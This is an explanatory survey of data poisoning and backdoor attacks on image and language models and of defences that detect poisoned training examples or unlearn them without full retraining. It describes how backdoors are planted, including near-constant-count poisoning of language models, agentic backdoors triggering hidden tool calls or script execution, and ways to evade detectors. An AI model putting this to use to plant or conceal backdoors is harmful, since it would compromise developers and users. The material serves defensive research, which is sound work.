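# Defences against data poisoning and unlearning attacks that avoid full retraining

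## How training data and deletion requests can be used to attack a model

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model misbehaves. The attacker does not need to break into the developer's computers, because developers gather much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish, and often commission more from outside contractors. Large image datasets are particularly exposed because they index images by web address, and the domains in those addresses can expire. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, recounts a finding by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that someone who bought the expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

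Attackers can also exploit deletion requests. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, and a company that has already trained a model on the data may have to alter the model too. An attacker can send a deletion request like anyone else. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and P., 2025) presents an attack in which deleting clean examples switches on a harmful behaviour that the attacker planted in weak form during training.

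### Kinds of poisoning

Researchers usually sort poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse overall. In an early example, a spam filter learns from spam filled with words from legitimate mail and then starts to block legitimate mail. The model's owner can usually detect such an attack because accuracy on ordinary test data drops.

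Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a few inputs chosen in advance and leaves the rest alone. For example, a poisoned malware scanner might work normally but pass one particular file. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poison a language model that judges the sentiment of a text, to make it return the attacker's chosen verdict whenever the text contains a word such as "Disney".

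Clean-label poisoning is a method that can serve any of these aims. The attacker controls the examples but not their labels. This is normally the case for someone who uploads files to a malware database where antivirus tools do the labelling. Witches' Brew, one of the attacks considered in *Delta-Influence* (2024), a paper on unlearning poison, adds an imperceptible pattern to images and leaves every label unchanged, so a person checking the dataset would see an ordinary picture of a dog labelled "dog". Clean-label backdoors are stealthier than backdoors with false labels but, according to NIST, typically need more poisoned examples.

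### A running case: 500 images out of 50,000

An experiment from *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) will serve as the running example. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and poisoned 500 of them, or 1%. They turned 0.3% of each photograph's pixels white at the bottom right, which is about three pixels, and changed its label to class 0, aeroplanes. A model trained on this data learns to recognise the ten classes, but it also learns that white pixels in that corner mean "aeroplane". It labels an unaltered photograph of a frog correctly, but labels the same photograph an aeroplane if those three pixels are turned white.

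The attack success rate of such a model is the share of attacked inputs on which it does what the attacker wanted, here the share of triggered pictures that it calls aeroplanes. Its clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. A good backdoor keeps both high, so routine testing misses it. The poisoned CIFAR-10 model, for example, classified about 90.5% of ordinary test images correctly, which would not make its owner suspect an attack.

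A defender wants to lower the attack success rate without harming clean accuracy. Goel and colleagues also measure how often the model gives triggered images their true label, because a repaired model can still be wrong when the attack fails. For example, it might call the triggered frog a truck instead of the attacker's chosen label.

### Unlearning, and retraining as its yardstick

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it. The examples submitted for removal form the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. If the owner of the CIFAR-10 model has found all 500 altered images, those 500 are the forget set and the remaining 49,500 are the retain set.

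The simplest way to unlearn is to train a new model on the retain set. The new model has not been trained on the forget set, so it cannot carry any trace of it, and researchers therefore use retraining as the standard for judging methods that need less computation. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual definition, in which an unlearning method succeeds to the extent that nobody can tell its models from retrained ones. The definition compares distributions of models, because training runs with different random seeds produce slightly different weights. Exact unlearning gives the same distribution as retraining, while approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model and aims to come close with a fraction of the computation.

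By this standard, a model can forget an example and still classify it correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues give the case of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model trained on it can memorise the label and answer "chair", but a model retrained without it will not, because no other cat picture has that label. If the deleted photograph is instead one of thousands of correctly labelled cats, the retrained model is almost unchanged and still recognises the cat in it.

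All this assumes that the forget set contains all the poison. Suppose the owner has found only 350 of the 500 altered images. The retain set then has 49,650 images, 150 of which still carry the white pixels and the false label. Retraining on that set teaches the new model the same backdoor. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, retraining brought no improvement on triggered images when the owner had found less than 80% of the poison.

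*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the large effect of so few leftovers to regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. If the 500 errors had been random wrong labels, the 150 leftovers would mislead the model about those 150 pictures and hardly any others. But a trigger is a shared pattern with a shared label, so the model can learn the rule from a handful of cases and apply it to every triggered picture afterwards. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), a method for cases where only part of the poison has been found, starts from the same observation.

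The owner can therefore retrain from scratch without those 350 images and still end up with a model that is as backdoored as before. A faster method that perfectly imitated retraining would fail in the same way. Goel and colleagues describe unlearning for privacy as fundamentally a computational problem, where the aim is to reach a known target with less computation. They argue that undiscovered poison adds a statistical problem, because the owner has to infer something about examples that haven't been identified.

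### Removing examples and restoring behaviour

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" has been used for two different goals, and they propose a separate name for each. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour or concept that those examples represent, including anything the model learned about it from examples outside the forget set.

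Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure. Untraining aims for the model A(D \ S), retrained without S. Unlearning aims for A(D \ S_full), where S_full contains every training example of the behaviour, whether or not anyone has identified it. In their example, the dataset contains shapes and the forget set is two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets circles right because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the deleted star because there were few others like it. After unlearning, it fails on both circles and stars.

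For the CIFAR-10 owner with 350 of the 500 images, S is the 350 and S_full is the 500. A person who asks for a photograph to be deleted wants untraining, and does not mind if the model still recognises similar pictures. The owner of a poisoned model wants the backdoor gone. These goals coincide only when the forget set contains all of the poison. Otherwise they need different methods and tests. A common privacy test, the membership inference attack, checks whether a given example was in the training data. A repaired model could pass it on all 350 deleted images and still classify frogs as aeroplanes.

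The proposed definition of unlearning is a sketch, as its authors acknowledge. Its weakness is that a partial forget set does not determine which behaviour to remove. The defender can easily guess the behaviour if the examples share white pixels in a fixed corner, but may not notice what they share if the pattern is imperceptible. Most of the literature still uses "unlearning" for both tasks. Goel and colleagues use "corrective unlearning" for repairing a model when only part of the corrupted data has been identified, and Triantafillou and colleagues count this as unlearning in their narrower sense.

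### How little poison a language model needs

Older work on language models assumed that an attacker had to poison a certain share of the training text, for instance 0.1%. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, since 0.1% of their data is a vast amount of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset.

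Each of these documents contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers counted the attack as successful if perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the output is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over twenty times as much clean text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The planted behaviour there was compliance with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean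 examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate.

The figure of 250, though, comes from a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to plant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Later work supports focusing on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but it puts the number needed higher. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents fine-tuned to make hidden tool calls, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour, in which an agent downloads and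 runs the attacker's script. The backdoor survived later training on clean data and grew stronger with model size, but it weakened sharply when they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500.

Because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents however large the clean corpus is, the success of a clean-up depends on how many remain. If an attack needs 250 documents, an attacker can overcome a filter that removes 90% of the poison by publishing 2,500. Retraining after a partial search has the same weakness, since the documents the search missed may be enough for the attack to work.

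### What the defender has to work with

The choice of repair depends mostly on what the owner holds. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 32 backdoor defences, record for each defence whether it takes the backdoored model, a sample of clean data or the poisoned dataset as input. Taking into account how much of the poison the owner has identified, the main situations are these:

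- All of the poison. The owner can retrain without it, or try approximate unlearning, for example by fine-tuning the model on the retain set or by gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set. Certified unlearning adds a proved limit on how far the result can differ from retraining.
- Part of the poison. Imitating retraining no longer helps against a backdoor. Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the weights that matter far more to the identified poison than to the rest of the data, and Potion builds on it. REM steers the corruption into newly added neurons and then drops or deactivates them.
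- Some clean data and none of the poison, a common position for someone who has downloaded a finished model. The owner can fine-tune on the clean data, prune neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, or use a method such as Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the likely trigger.
- Only the weights. Channel Lipschitzness pruning, from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022), calculates from the weights how strongly each channel, one of the feature detectors in a layer, can react to a change in the input. It then removes the most sensitive channels.

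An owner may also hold the entire poisoned dataset without knowing which examples are bad, and so has to search for them first. Activation Clustering, for instance, groups training examples by the model's internal response to them, in the hope that the poisoned ones form their own cluster. NIST notes that such methods work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Goel and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a search of web-scale data to find every poisoned example, so an owner who starts with none identified will usually find only some of them.

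## Finding the poisoned examples after training

An owner often learns of an attack from a single wrong output. For example, a permission system might give an unknown user administrator rights, or a tester might notice that the CIFAR-10 model classifies a frog with white corner pixels as an aeroplane. In the second case, the owner has one affected input and needs to work out which of the 50,000 training images caused the error. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on code-completion models, calls tracing an attack to its source "poisoning forensics".

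Recall and precision measure how well such a search has gone. Recall, which papers on corrective unlearning call the discovery rate, is the share of the poisoned examples that the search finds. Precision is the share of the flagged examples that are poisoned. Suppose a search of the 50,000 images has 90% recall and 90% precision. It finds 450 of the 500 poisoned images and misses 50. Those 450 are 90% of the flagged images, so the search also flags 50 clean ones. If the owner deletes all 500 flagged images, 49,500 remain, of which 50 are poisoned.

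The search wrongly flags 50 clean images and misses 50 poisoned ones. Losing 50 of the 49,500 clean images will hardly affect accuracy, but the 50 missed images may preserve part of the backdoor. Precision of 90% is also hard to reach because so few of the images are poisoned. If a detector wrongly flags just 1% of the clean images, it adds 495 of them to the list, and precision falls to about 48%.

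### Influence functions

The direct way to find out whether a training image caused an error is to retrain without it and look at the output again. For the CIFAR-10 owner that would take 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. An influence function estimates how much the loss on one test input would change if one training example counted for slightly less. (The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example.)

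The model's weights are θ, the loss on example z is L(z, θ), and the average loss over all n training examples is R(θ). Training finds weights θ₀ that minimise R, where the gradient (the slope in every direction) is zero: ∇R(θ₀) = 0. The derivation has four steps.

1. Take a small amount of weight δ away from the training example z. The best weights now minimise R(θ) − δL(z, θ), so at the new optimum ∇R(θ) = δ∇L(z, θ).
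2. The new optimum lies close to the old one, at θ₀ + Δ. Over such a short distance the slope of R changes by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how R curves. Since the slope was zero at θ₀, it is now about HΔ.
3. Putting these together gives HΔ ≈ δ∇L(z, θ₀), and therefore Δ ≈ δH⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀). This is how far the weights move.
4. The loss on the test input changes by its own gradient times that movement. Dividing by δ gives the influence of z on the test input:

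influence(z, z_test) = ∇L(z_test, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

Deleting z removes its full weight of 1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is the influence divided by n. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula because they add weight instead of removing it.

To trace the backdoor, the owner pairs the triggered frog with the label the model gave it, "aeroplane", and calculates its influence score with every training image. A high positive score means the loss on "this frog is an aeroplane" would rise without that image, so the image helped cause the mistake. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. This matters a good deal for a backdoor because the model learns the same rule from 499 other images, so removing any one of them changes little.

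The method works well in simple models. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmissions on data that included only four children, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model made errors on other children. Those four patients had influence scores 30 to 40 times as high as the next patient's. They also flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, a measure that can be computed without an affected test input. Checking the emails in that order repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

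### Why the scores are costly and noisy in deep networks

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million weights, that means more than 100 trillion entries, and the time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the matrix by approximating H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once for each test input, using only multiplications of H by a vector. They then combine the result with the gradient of each training example. Later methods such as EK-FAC and DataInf replace the Hessian with a simpler approximation. Every search still needs a gradient for every training example, and *LoRIF* (2026) identifies storing or recomputing those gradients as a separate bottleneck.

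The derivation also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Deep networks have flat directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that this leaves the Hessian without an inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of an approximate Hessian. This makes the calculation possible, but the result approximates a formula whose assumptions do not hold.

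The accuracy of influence estimates depends on the network. In a small network with 2,616 weights, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted changes in loss and the changes they measured by further training without each example. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates in shallow networks but often wrong ones in deep and wide networks such as ResNet-50. Part of the error comes from approximating the Hessian. Hong (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, found that scores improve consistently as the approximation gets closer to the true Hessian. Randomness in training also adds noise. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes averaging the scores over models trained with different random seeds, which helps but multiplies the computation needed.

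Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, tested how well attribution methods find backdoor examples. They added small corner triggers to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class, with a different trigger per class. For a triggered test image, a perfect method would rank the 50 training images with the same trigger first. Influence scores based on EK-FAC put only 5.8% of them in the top 50, and TRAK, a related method, did no better than chance. Comparing images by the network's internal features put 98.5% of them there. Their own method, which measures how much less certain a prediction would be without a given set of examples, put all 50 there.

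According to *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), influence functions are good at finding poisoned instructions in a language model's training data when the attacker uses one trigger. Their accuracy drops significantly when there are several triggers, while the accuracy of feature similarity drops less.

### Delta-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, use the influence function to find training images whose score drops sharply when the affected test input changes, rather than images with a high score. Their method needs the trained model, the full training set and one affected test input, but it does not require knowing the kind of attack.

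For the triggered frog, the procedure starts with the influence of all 50,000 training images on "this frog is an aeroplane". It then gives the frog a random label and distorts the picture, for instance by blurring it, rotating it or changing its colours, and calculates all the scores again. A poisoned image supported the link between the white pixels and "aeroplane", so its score falls sharply once that link is broken. The score of a clean image usually changes little or moves in no consistent direction. (Li and colleagues print the formula with Koh and Liang's minus sign, although a fall in the score fits the version without it.)

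A single distortion gives a weak test, because some clean images also lose influence by chance. The method repeats the test with several distortions and flags an image only if its score falls past a threshold in nearly all of them, typically all but one. Most of the poison is found by assigning a random label, while the distortions reduce false alarms. On a patch-trigger attack like the one in the running case, changing only the label gave 97.5% recall and 4.0% precision. Changing the label and distorting the image raised recall to 99.1% and precision to 17.6%.

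The researchers tried three attacks on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The first attack used a visible corner patch, the second used an imperceptible pattern spread over the whole image, and the third, Witches' Brew, was a clean-label attack aimed at one test image. They poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10, and 125 or 350 in CIFAR-100. After the owner retrained without the flagged images, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset, compared with three for the next best methods.

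Recall was at least 96.9% for both trigger attacks on both datasets. Precision was much lower, between 2.1% and 37.3% across the six combinations. In the CIFAR-10 patch attack, 99.1% recall at 17.6% precision means the method flagged roughly 2,800 images to catch about 495. Retraining can tolerate this because the 2,300 clean images flagged are less than 5% of the data. Gradient ascent and weight-dampening methods tolerate it less well because they act directly on whatever is in the forget set, and Li and colleagues found that false alarms considerably reduced accuracy with these methods.

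On CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the images poisoned by Witches' Brew, yet retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed the 80.6% it had missed, the attack still succeeded every time. Evidently a few of the 500 poisoned images caused the whole effect, so a repair can work despite low recall. When they started the search from a known poisoned training image instead of the affected test image, recall on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.4% and the attack still worked.

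Detection is more precise if the owner can find several affected inputs. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, precision against the patch attack rose from 49.0% with one affected input to 66.7% with five, but hardly improved with ten. Detection on Imagenette normally took about half an hour on one data-centre graphics processor.

These results look better than an owner should expect, for two reasons. The researchers chose the thresholds by measuring detection on a validation set, which requires some examples already known to be poisoned. They also left out the plain feature comparison that did so well in Tailor and colleagues' experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires influence functions.

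### Detection from internal activations

The older approach does not need an affected input. It examines the activations, the numbers a network computes internally for each image, and assumes that those of poisoned images are detectably different. Two methods from 2018 became the model for later ones. Activation clustering splits each class's activations in the last hidden layer into two groups and treats the smaller one as poison. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and flags the images that lie furthest along it.

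Li and colleagues tested both on their CIFAR-10 patch attack, along with EK-FAC, TRAK and a detector of artificial patterns in an image's frequencies. The last column is calculated from their recall and precision figures.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Images flagged (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 94.9% | 2.2% | 21,600 |
| Spectral signatures | 88.3% | 3.6% | 12,300 |
| Frequency detector | 72.3% | 8.0% | 4,500 |
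| TRAK | 93.6% | 1.9% | 24,600 |
| EK-FAC influence | 67.1% | 2.8% | 12,000 |
| Delta-Influence | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,800 |

Activation clustering catches most of the poison, but only by discarding over 40% of the dataset. It can split any set of images in two, and the smaller group may not contain much poison. The table also shows why EK-FAC finds 67.1% of the poison here but did badly in Tailor and colleagues' test, where it could flag only 50 training examples per test image instead of thousands.

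Clean-label attacks then removed much of the trace these methods look for. *SAGE* tests activation clustering on four clean-label backdoors that each poison 1% of CIFAR-10. Clustering cut the success rate of one, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%. The other three belong to the Wicked Oddities family, in which the attacker carefully selects the images to poison. Their success rates stayed between 89% and 94%, practically the same as with no defence.

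SAGE avoids this problem by using slightly more knowledge from the owner, who supplies 22 checked images, two of them known to be poisoned. The method flags training images whose features resemble the poisoned pair more than the clean ones. Against targeted attacks without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while removing fewer than 1,000 images in total. It was weaker against the four backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time. The two confirmed examples may also be hard to get, because professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind in a test that *SAGE* cites.

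### Two pipelines for language models

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) revives activation-based detection for a different situation, in which the owner has downloaded a backdoored language model and has a small set of clean text but not the original training data. DUP therefore cannot search for poisoned training examples, so it monitors users' inputs and flags those that seem to contain a trigger.

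The detector combines two measurements. The first is how far an input's activations are from those of clean text, using the three layers that best separate the classes. The second applies the spectral idea to the changes in activations from one layer to the next, because a trigger tends to push all these changes in a single direction. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag about 5% of clean inputs.

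DUP then uses the flagged inputs as the forget set. It freezes the model and trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, so that the adapted model's outputs differ as much as possible from the original's on flagged inputs but still give the right label on clean ones.

Across three text-classification datasets, four attacks and four models of up to 3 billion parameters, the detector missed 6.3% of triggered inputs on average and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. It did worse in some cases, for example missing 44% of triggered inputs to BERT, an older language model, on a film-review dataset when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word. After the repair, attack success on that dataset was still below 6% for every attack and model, with clean accuracy between 83.5% and 92.0%. Hu and colleagues also tested attackers who use training to make the activations of poisoned examples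 resemble those of clean text, which raised the success rate of one attack on BERT from 5.8% to 12.3%.

The repair is easier on film reviews because they are either positive or negative, so pushing the model away from the attacker's answer pushes it towards the correct one. With ten possible answers, the model could move to another wrong answer. The attackers also poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than in the running case. The owner cannot begin the repair until some triggered inputs have arrived.

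Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, search the training data. They study models that summarise documents, and attacks that need no trigger, so the poisoned model misbehaves on ordinary documents. The poisoned examples teach it to reverse the sentiment of a text, add toxic language, change facts or portray social groups unfairly.

The pipeline first uses DataInf to calculate each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, and keeps the 20% with the strongest influence in either direction. Separate programs then check these candidates for each kind of damage. One flags summaries whose sentiment is the opposite of their source's. Gradient ascent on the flagged examples then removes their effect, and stops if summary quality falls below 95% of its starting level.

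According to the abstract, detection precision was 85% to 92% across nine models and six datasets. This is far above the figures for Delta-Influence, but the task was easier because 10% of the examples in the main detection test were poisoned, rather than 1%, and the checking programs targeted exactly the four kinds of damage that the researchers planted. An attack with a different aim might pass all the checks, and Thota and Nilizadeh accept that new attacks may require new checks.

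The recall figures are inconsistent. For BART-Large, one of the summarisation models, the top 20% of candidates contained 86% of the sentiment poison, yet the paper reports 93% recall after the checks. Checking can only shorten the list, so it cannot raise recall. If the 93% counts only the poison among the candidates, the true recall is about 80%. An attacker can also lower recall by spreading the poison evenly over high, medium and low influence. When the researchers did this, reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

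Gradient ascent removed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, and retraining without the detected examples removed it in 100%. The paper lists 14 minutes for gradient ascent and 18 for retraining. Both also need the influence scores, which take another 14 minutes, bringing the totals to 28 and 32 minutes. On models this small, an owner would do better to retrain. Gradient ascent saves substantial time on larger language models, where the influence scores take about three hours to compute once and each round of unlearning takes about eight minutes, compared with several hours for each retraining.

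## Removing poisoned examples when all of them are known

If the owner of the CIFAR-10 model has found all 500 altered images, retraining without them would remove the backdoor. The remaining question is how close approximate unlearning can come to that result with less computation.

### The standard updates

Most of these methods combine two quantities. L_retain(θ) is the average loss on the retain set when the model has weights θ, and L_forget(θ) is the average loss on the forget set.

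The simplest method carries on with ordinary training but leaves out the forget set. Each step moves the weights a short distance down the slope of the retain loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L_retain(θ)

Here η is the step size. Deleting 1% of the data should not move the best weights far, so a few more passes over the retain set might be enough to reach them. Noisy training makes the same update but adds a random vector ξ to the gradient at every step:

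θ ← θ − η(∇L_retain(θ) + ξ)

The noise helps to blur what the model learned from particular examples, and some versions come with proofs.

Gradient ascent uses only the forget set. It minimises −L_forget(θ), which makes the model steadily worse at reproducing the labels of the deleted examples. The original version stored every gradient from training and reversed those that came from the forget set. That takes too much memory for a large model, so the usual version now calculates new gradients from the trained model. The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point.

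NegGrad+ combines descent and ascent. It minimises

β L_retain(θ) − (1 − β) L_forget(θ)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The retain term is there to hold the model together while the forget term pushes the deleted examples out.

Some methods save computation by changing only the last few layers of the network. CFk continues to train the last k layers on the retain set, while EUk resets those layers to random values and trains them again. In both cases the earlier layers keep whatever they learned from the poison.

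SCRUB makes two copies of the poisoned model, a fixed "teacher" and a "student" that it trains. It compares their outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The student minimises

average over the retain set of [KL(teacher‖student) + loss] − average over the forget set of KL(teacher‖student)

The student therefore learns to agree with the teacher about an ordinary frog and to disagree about a frog with white corner pixels.

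### Eight methods with a tenth of the training compute

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested these seven methods and Selective Synaptic Dampening in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They gave each method every poisoned example as its forget set and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The limit was 10 epochs (passes through the data) for ResNet-18, which they had trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and one epoch for GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters that they had fine-tuned for 10 epochs on 25,000 IMDb film reviews.

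One of their attacks was indiscriminate. The attacker picks a set of weights that performs badly, then alters training images until the average gradient at those weights is close to zero, so that training can settle there. With 1,250 poisoned images, 2.5% of CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell to 69.62%. These are the accuracies after repair:

| Repair | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.62% |
| Continued training | 86.69% |
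| SCRUB | 84.15% |
| Last three layers, continued training (CFk) | 63.80% |
| Last three layers, reset and retrained (EUk) | 43.26% |
| NegGrad+ | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% |
| Retraining from scratch | 89.24% |

Continued training recovered about 17 of the 20 points that the attack had cost, and most of that gain came in the first two epochs. SCRUB recovered more than 14 points, which is hard to square with the paper's statement that it "completely fails" against indiscriminate poisoning. Both last-layer methods left the model worse than it was before the repair. NegGrad+ and gradient ascent reduced it to guessing among ten classes. (The paper puts noisy training in the same 10% column, although the accompanying text names only the other two.)

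This attack is easier to carry out in a laboratory than in practice. The researchers let the attacker change the poisoned images without limit and acknowledge that such an attack may not be realistic.

Continued training did much worse against targeted poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues used Witches' Brew to alter 750 images so that ResNet-18 would misclassify one chosen test image. Continued training and the two last-layer methods generally preserved test accuracy but did little or nothing to stop the attack. Gradient ascent weakened the attack somewhat but lowered accuracy by well over 10 points. Witches' Brew failed on about 70 of the 100 target images before any repair, so these results come from the remaining 30 or so.

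For GPT-2, the researchers flipped the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney". No method both removed this backdoor and kept the model working as well as a retrained one. Resetting the last three layers cut test accuracy to zero, probably because the model could no longer produce sensible text.

Test accuracy can show whether a repair has worked against indiscriminate poison, but not whether it has stopped a targeted attack or a backdoor.

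### The Gaussian poison test

Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a harmless poison solely to reveal whether a model still carries traces of deleted examples. The test on CIFAR-10 has five steps.

1. Pick 750 training images at random and add a different pattern of Gaussian noise, ξ, to each. Keep the correct labels and store the noise.
2. Train the model on the altered dataset.
3. Take the clean original of each altered image and calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise the loss fastest.
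4. Calculate the score ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖), where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. It measures how closely the gradient lines up with the stored noise.
5. Run the unlearning method on the 750 altered images and calculate the scores again.

If a model has never been trained on the noise, g and ξ are independent and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on a noisy image tends to lower the loss in the direction of its noise, which shifts the mean. In one ResNet-18 model, the mean was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy training, compared with 0.013 for fresh noise. A shift of 0.234 is small for a single image, but over 750 images the standard error of the mean is about 0.037, so the shift is more than six standard errors from zero.

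The researchers turned the scores into a detection rate. They set a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise patterns and counted how many of the real ones it catches. After perfect unlearning it would catch 1% of those as well. The results for ResNet-18 with 750 altered images were:

| Repair | Detection rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | not given |
| Continued training | 2.8% | 90.2% |
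| Last three layers, continued training | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Last three layers, reset and retrained | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy training | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retraining from scratch | 1.0% (expected) | 89.9% |

Noisy training came closest to retraining and lost less than three points of accuracy. It did less well on GPT-2, where the researchers added the noise to the words' numerical representations. The detection rate there was 14.3% before repair, with 2.5% of the reviews poisoned and a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of fresh noise. Noisy training lowered the rate to 11.0% and SCRUB lowered it to 13.0%, but both models ended about seven points less accurate than a retrained one.

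An ordinary membership inference test missed these traces. It classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. A good classifier also has a low loss on many images it was never trained on, so a threshold strict enough to give 1% false alarms identifies hardly more than 1% of the real training examples. This was already true of the unrepaired model, so a model passes the test whether or not any repair method has been applied. Stronger membership tests require training hundreds of comparison models. The Gaussian test needs only one training run because the tester knows exactly which noise to look for.

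A low detection rate does not prove that the data is gone. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no test of a model's outputs can establish this. For any repaired model, they construct a second one that gives identical outputs but also contains all the internal features of the original, connected to the output by weights of zero. The Gaussian test can detect failed removal, but it has the same limit, because a pixel gradient depends only on how the output changes with the input.

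For someone repairing a poisoned model, failing the Gaussian test is also less serious than failing to stop Witches' Brew. The noise does no damage, so a remaining trace of it is a privacy problem and a sign that the model differs from a retrained one, but not evidence that an attack still works.

### Two explanations for why poison is hard to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that poisoned examples move the weights further than clean data does, so a repair must change the weights more and runs out of computation before it finishes.

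The test used logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained on features from a ResNet-18. Such a model has a single best set of weights, so the distance between two trained models' weights is meaningful. Removing up to 384 poisoned examples moved the weights much further than removing the same number of random clean ones, for both indiscriminate and targeted poison.

The other hypothesis is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data does not affect. For example, a linear classifier might be trained on images in which one corner pixel is black (value 0) in every clean image and white in every poisoned one. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies, so on a clean image the gradient for the corner pixel's weight is exactly zero. No amount of training on clean images would change that weight.

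To test this, the researchers generated 10,000 data points with 1,000 coordinates each, of which only the first 50 carried useful information. They trained a linear regression with 1,000 indiscriminately poisoned points and calculated the direction from its weights to those of a model trained without those points. The gradients on clean data were nearly perpendicular to that direction. For comparison, they removed 3,200 clean points, enough to move the weights equally far, so that the size of the shift could not explain the difference between the two cases. If the hypothesis is right, a repair has to use the poisoned examples.

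Both experiments fit the hypotheses, but they give limited support for the explanation of what happens in deep networks. The linear regression experiment used indiscriminate poison, which continued training mostly repaired in ResNet-18, so it does not explain why continued training failed against targeted poison. Too little computation does not explain every failure either. More steps generally helped noisy training to unlearn, but they did not help when the researchers reset the last layers.

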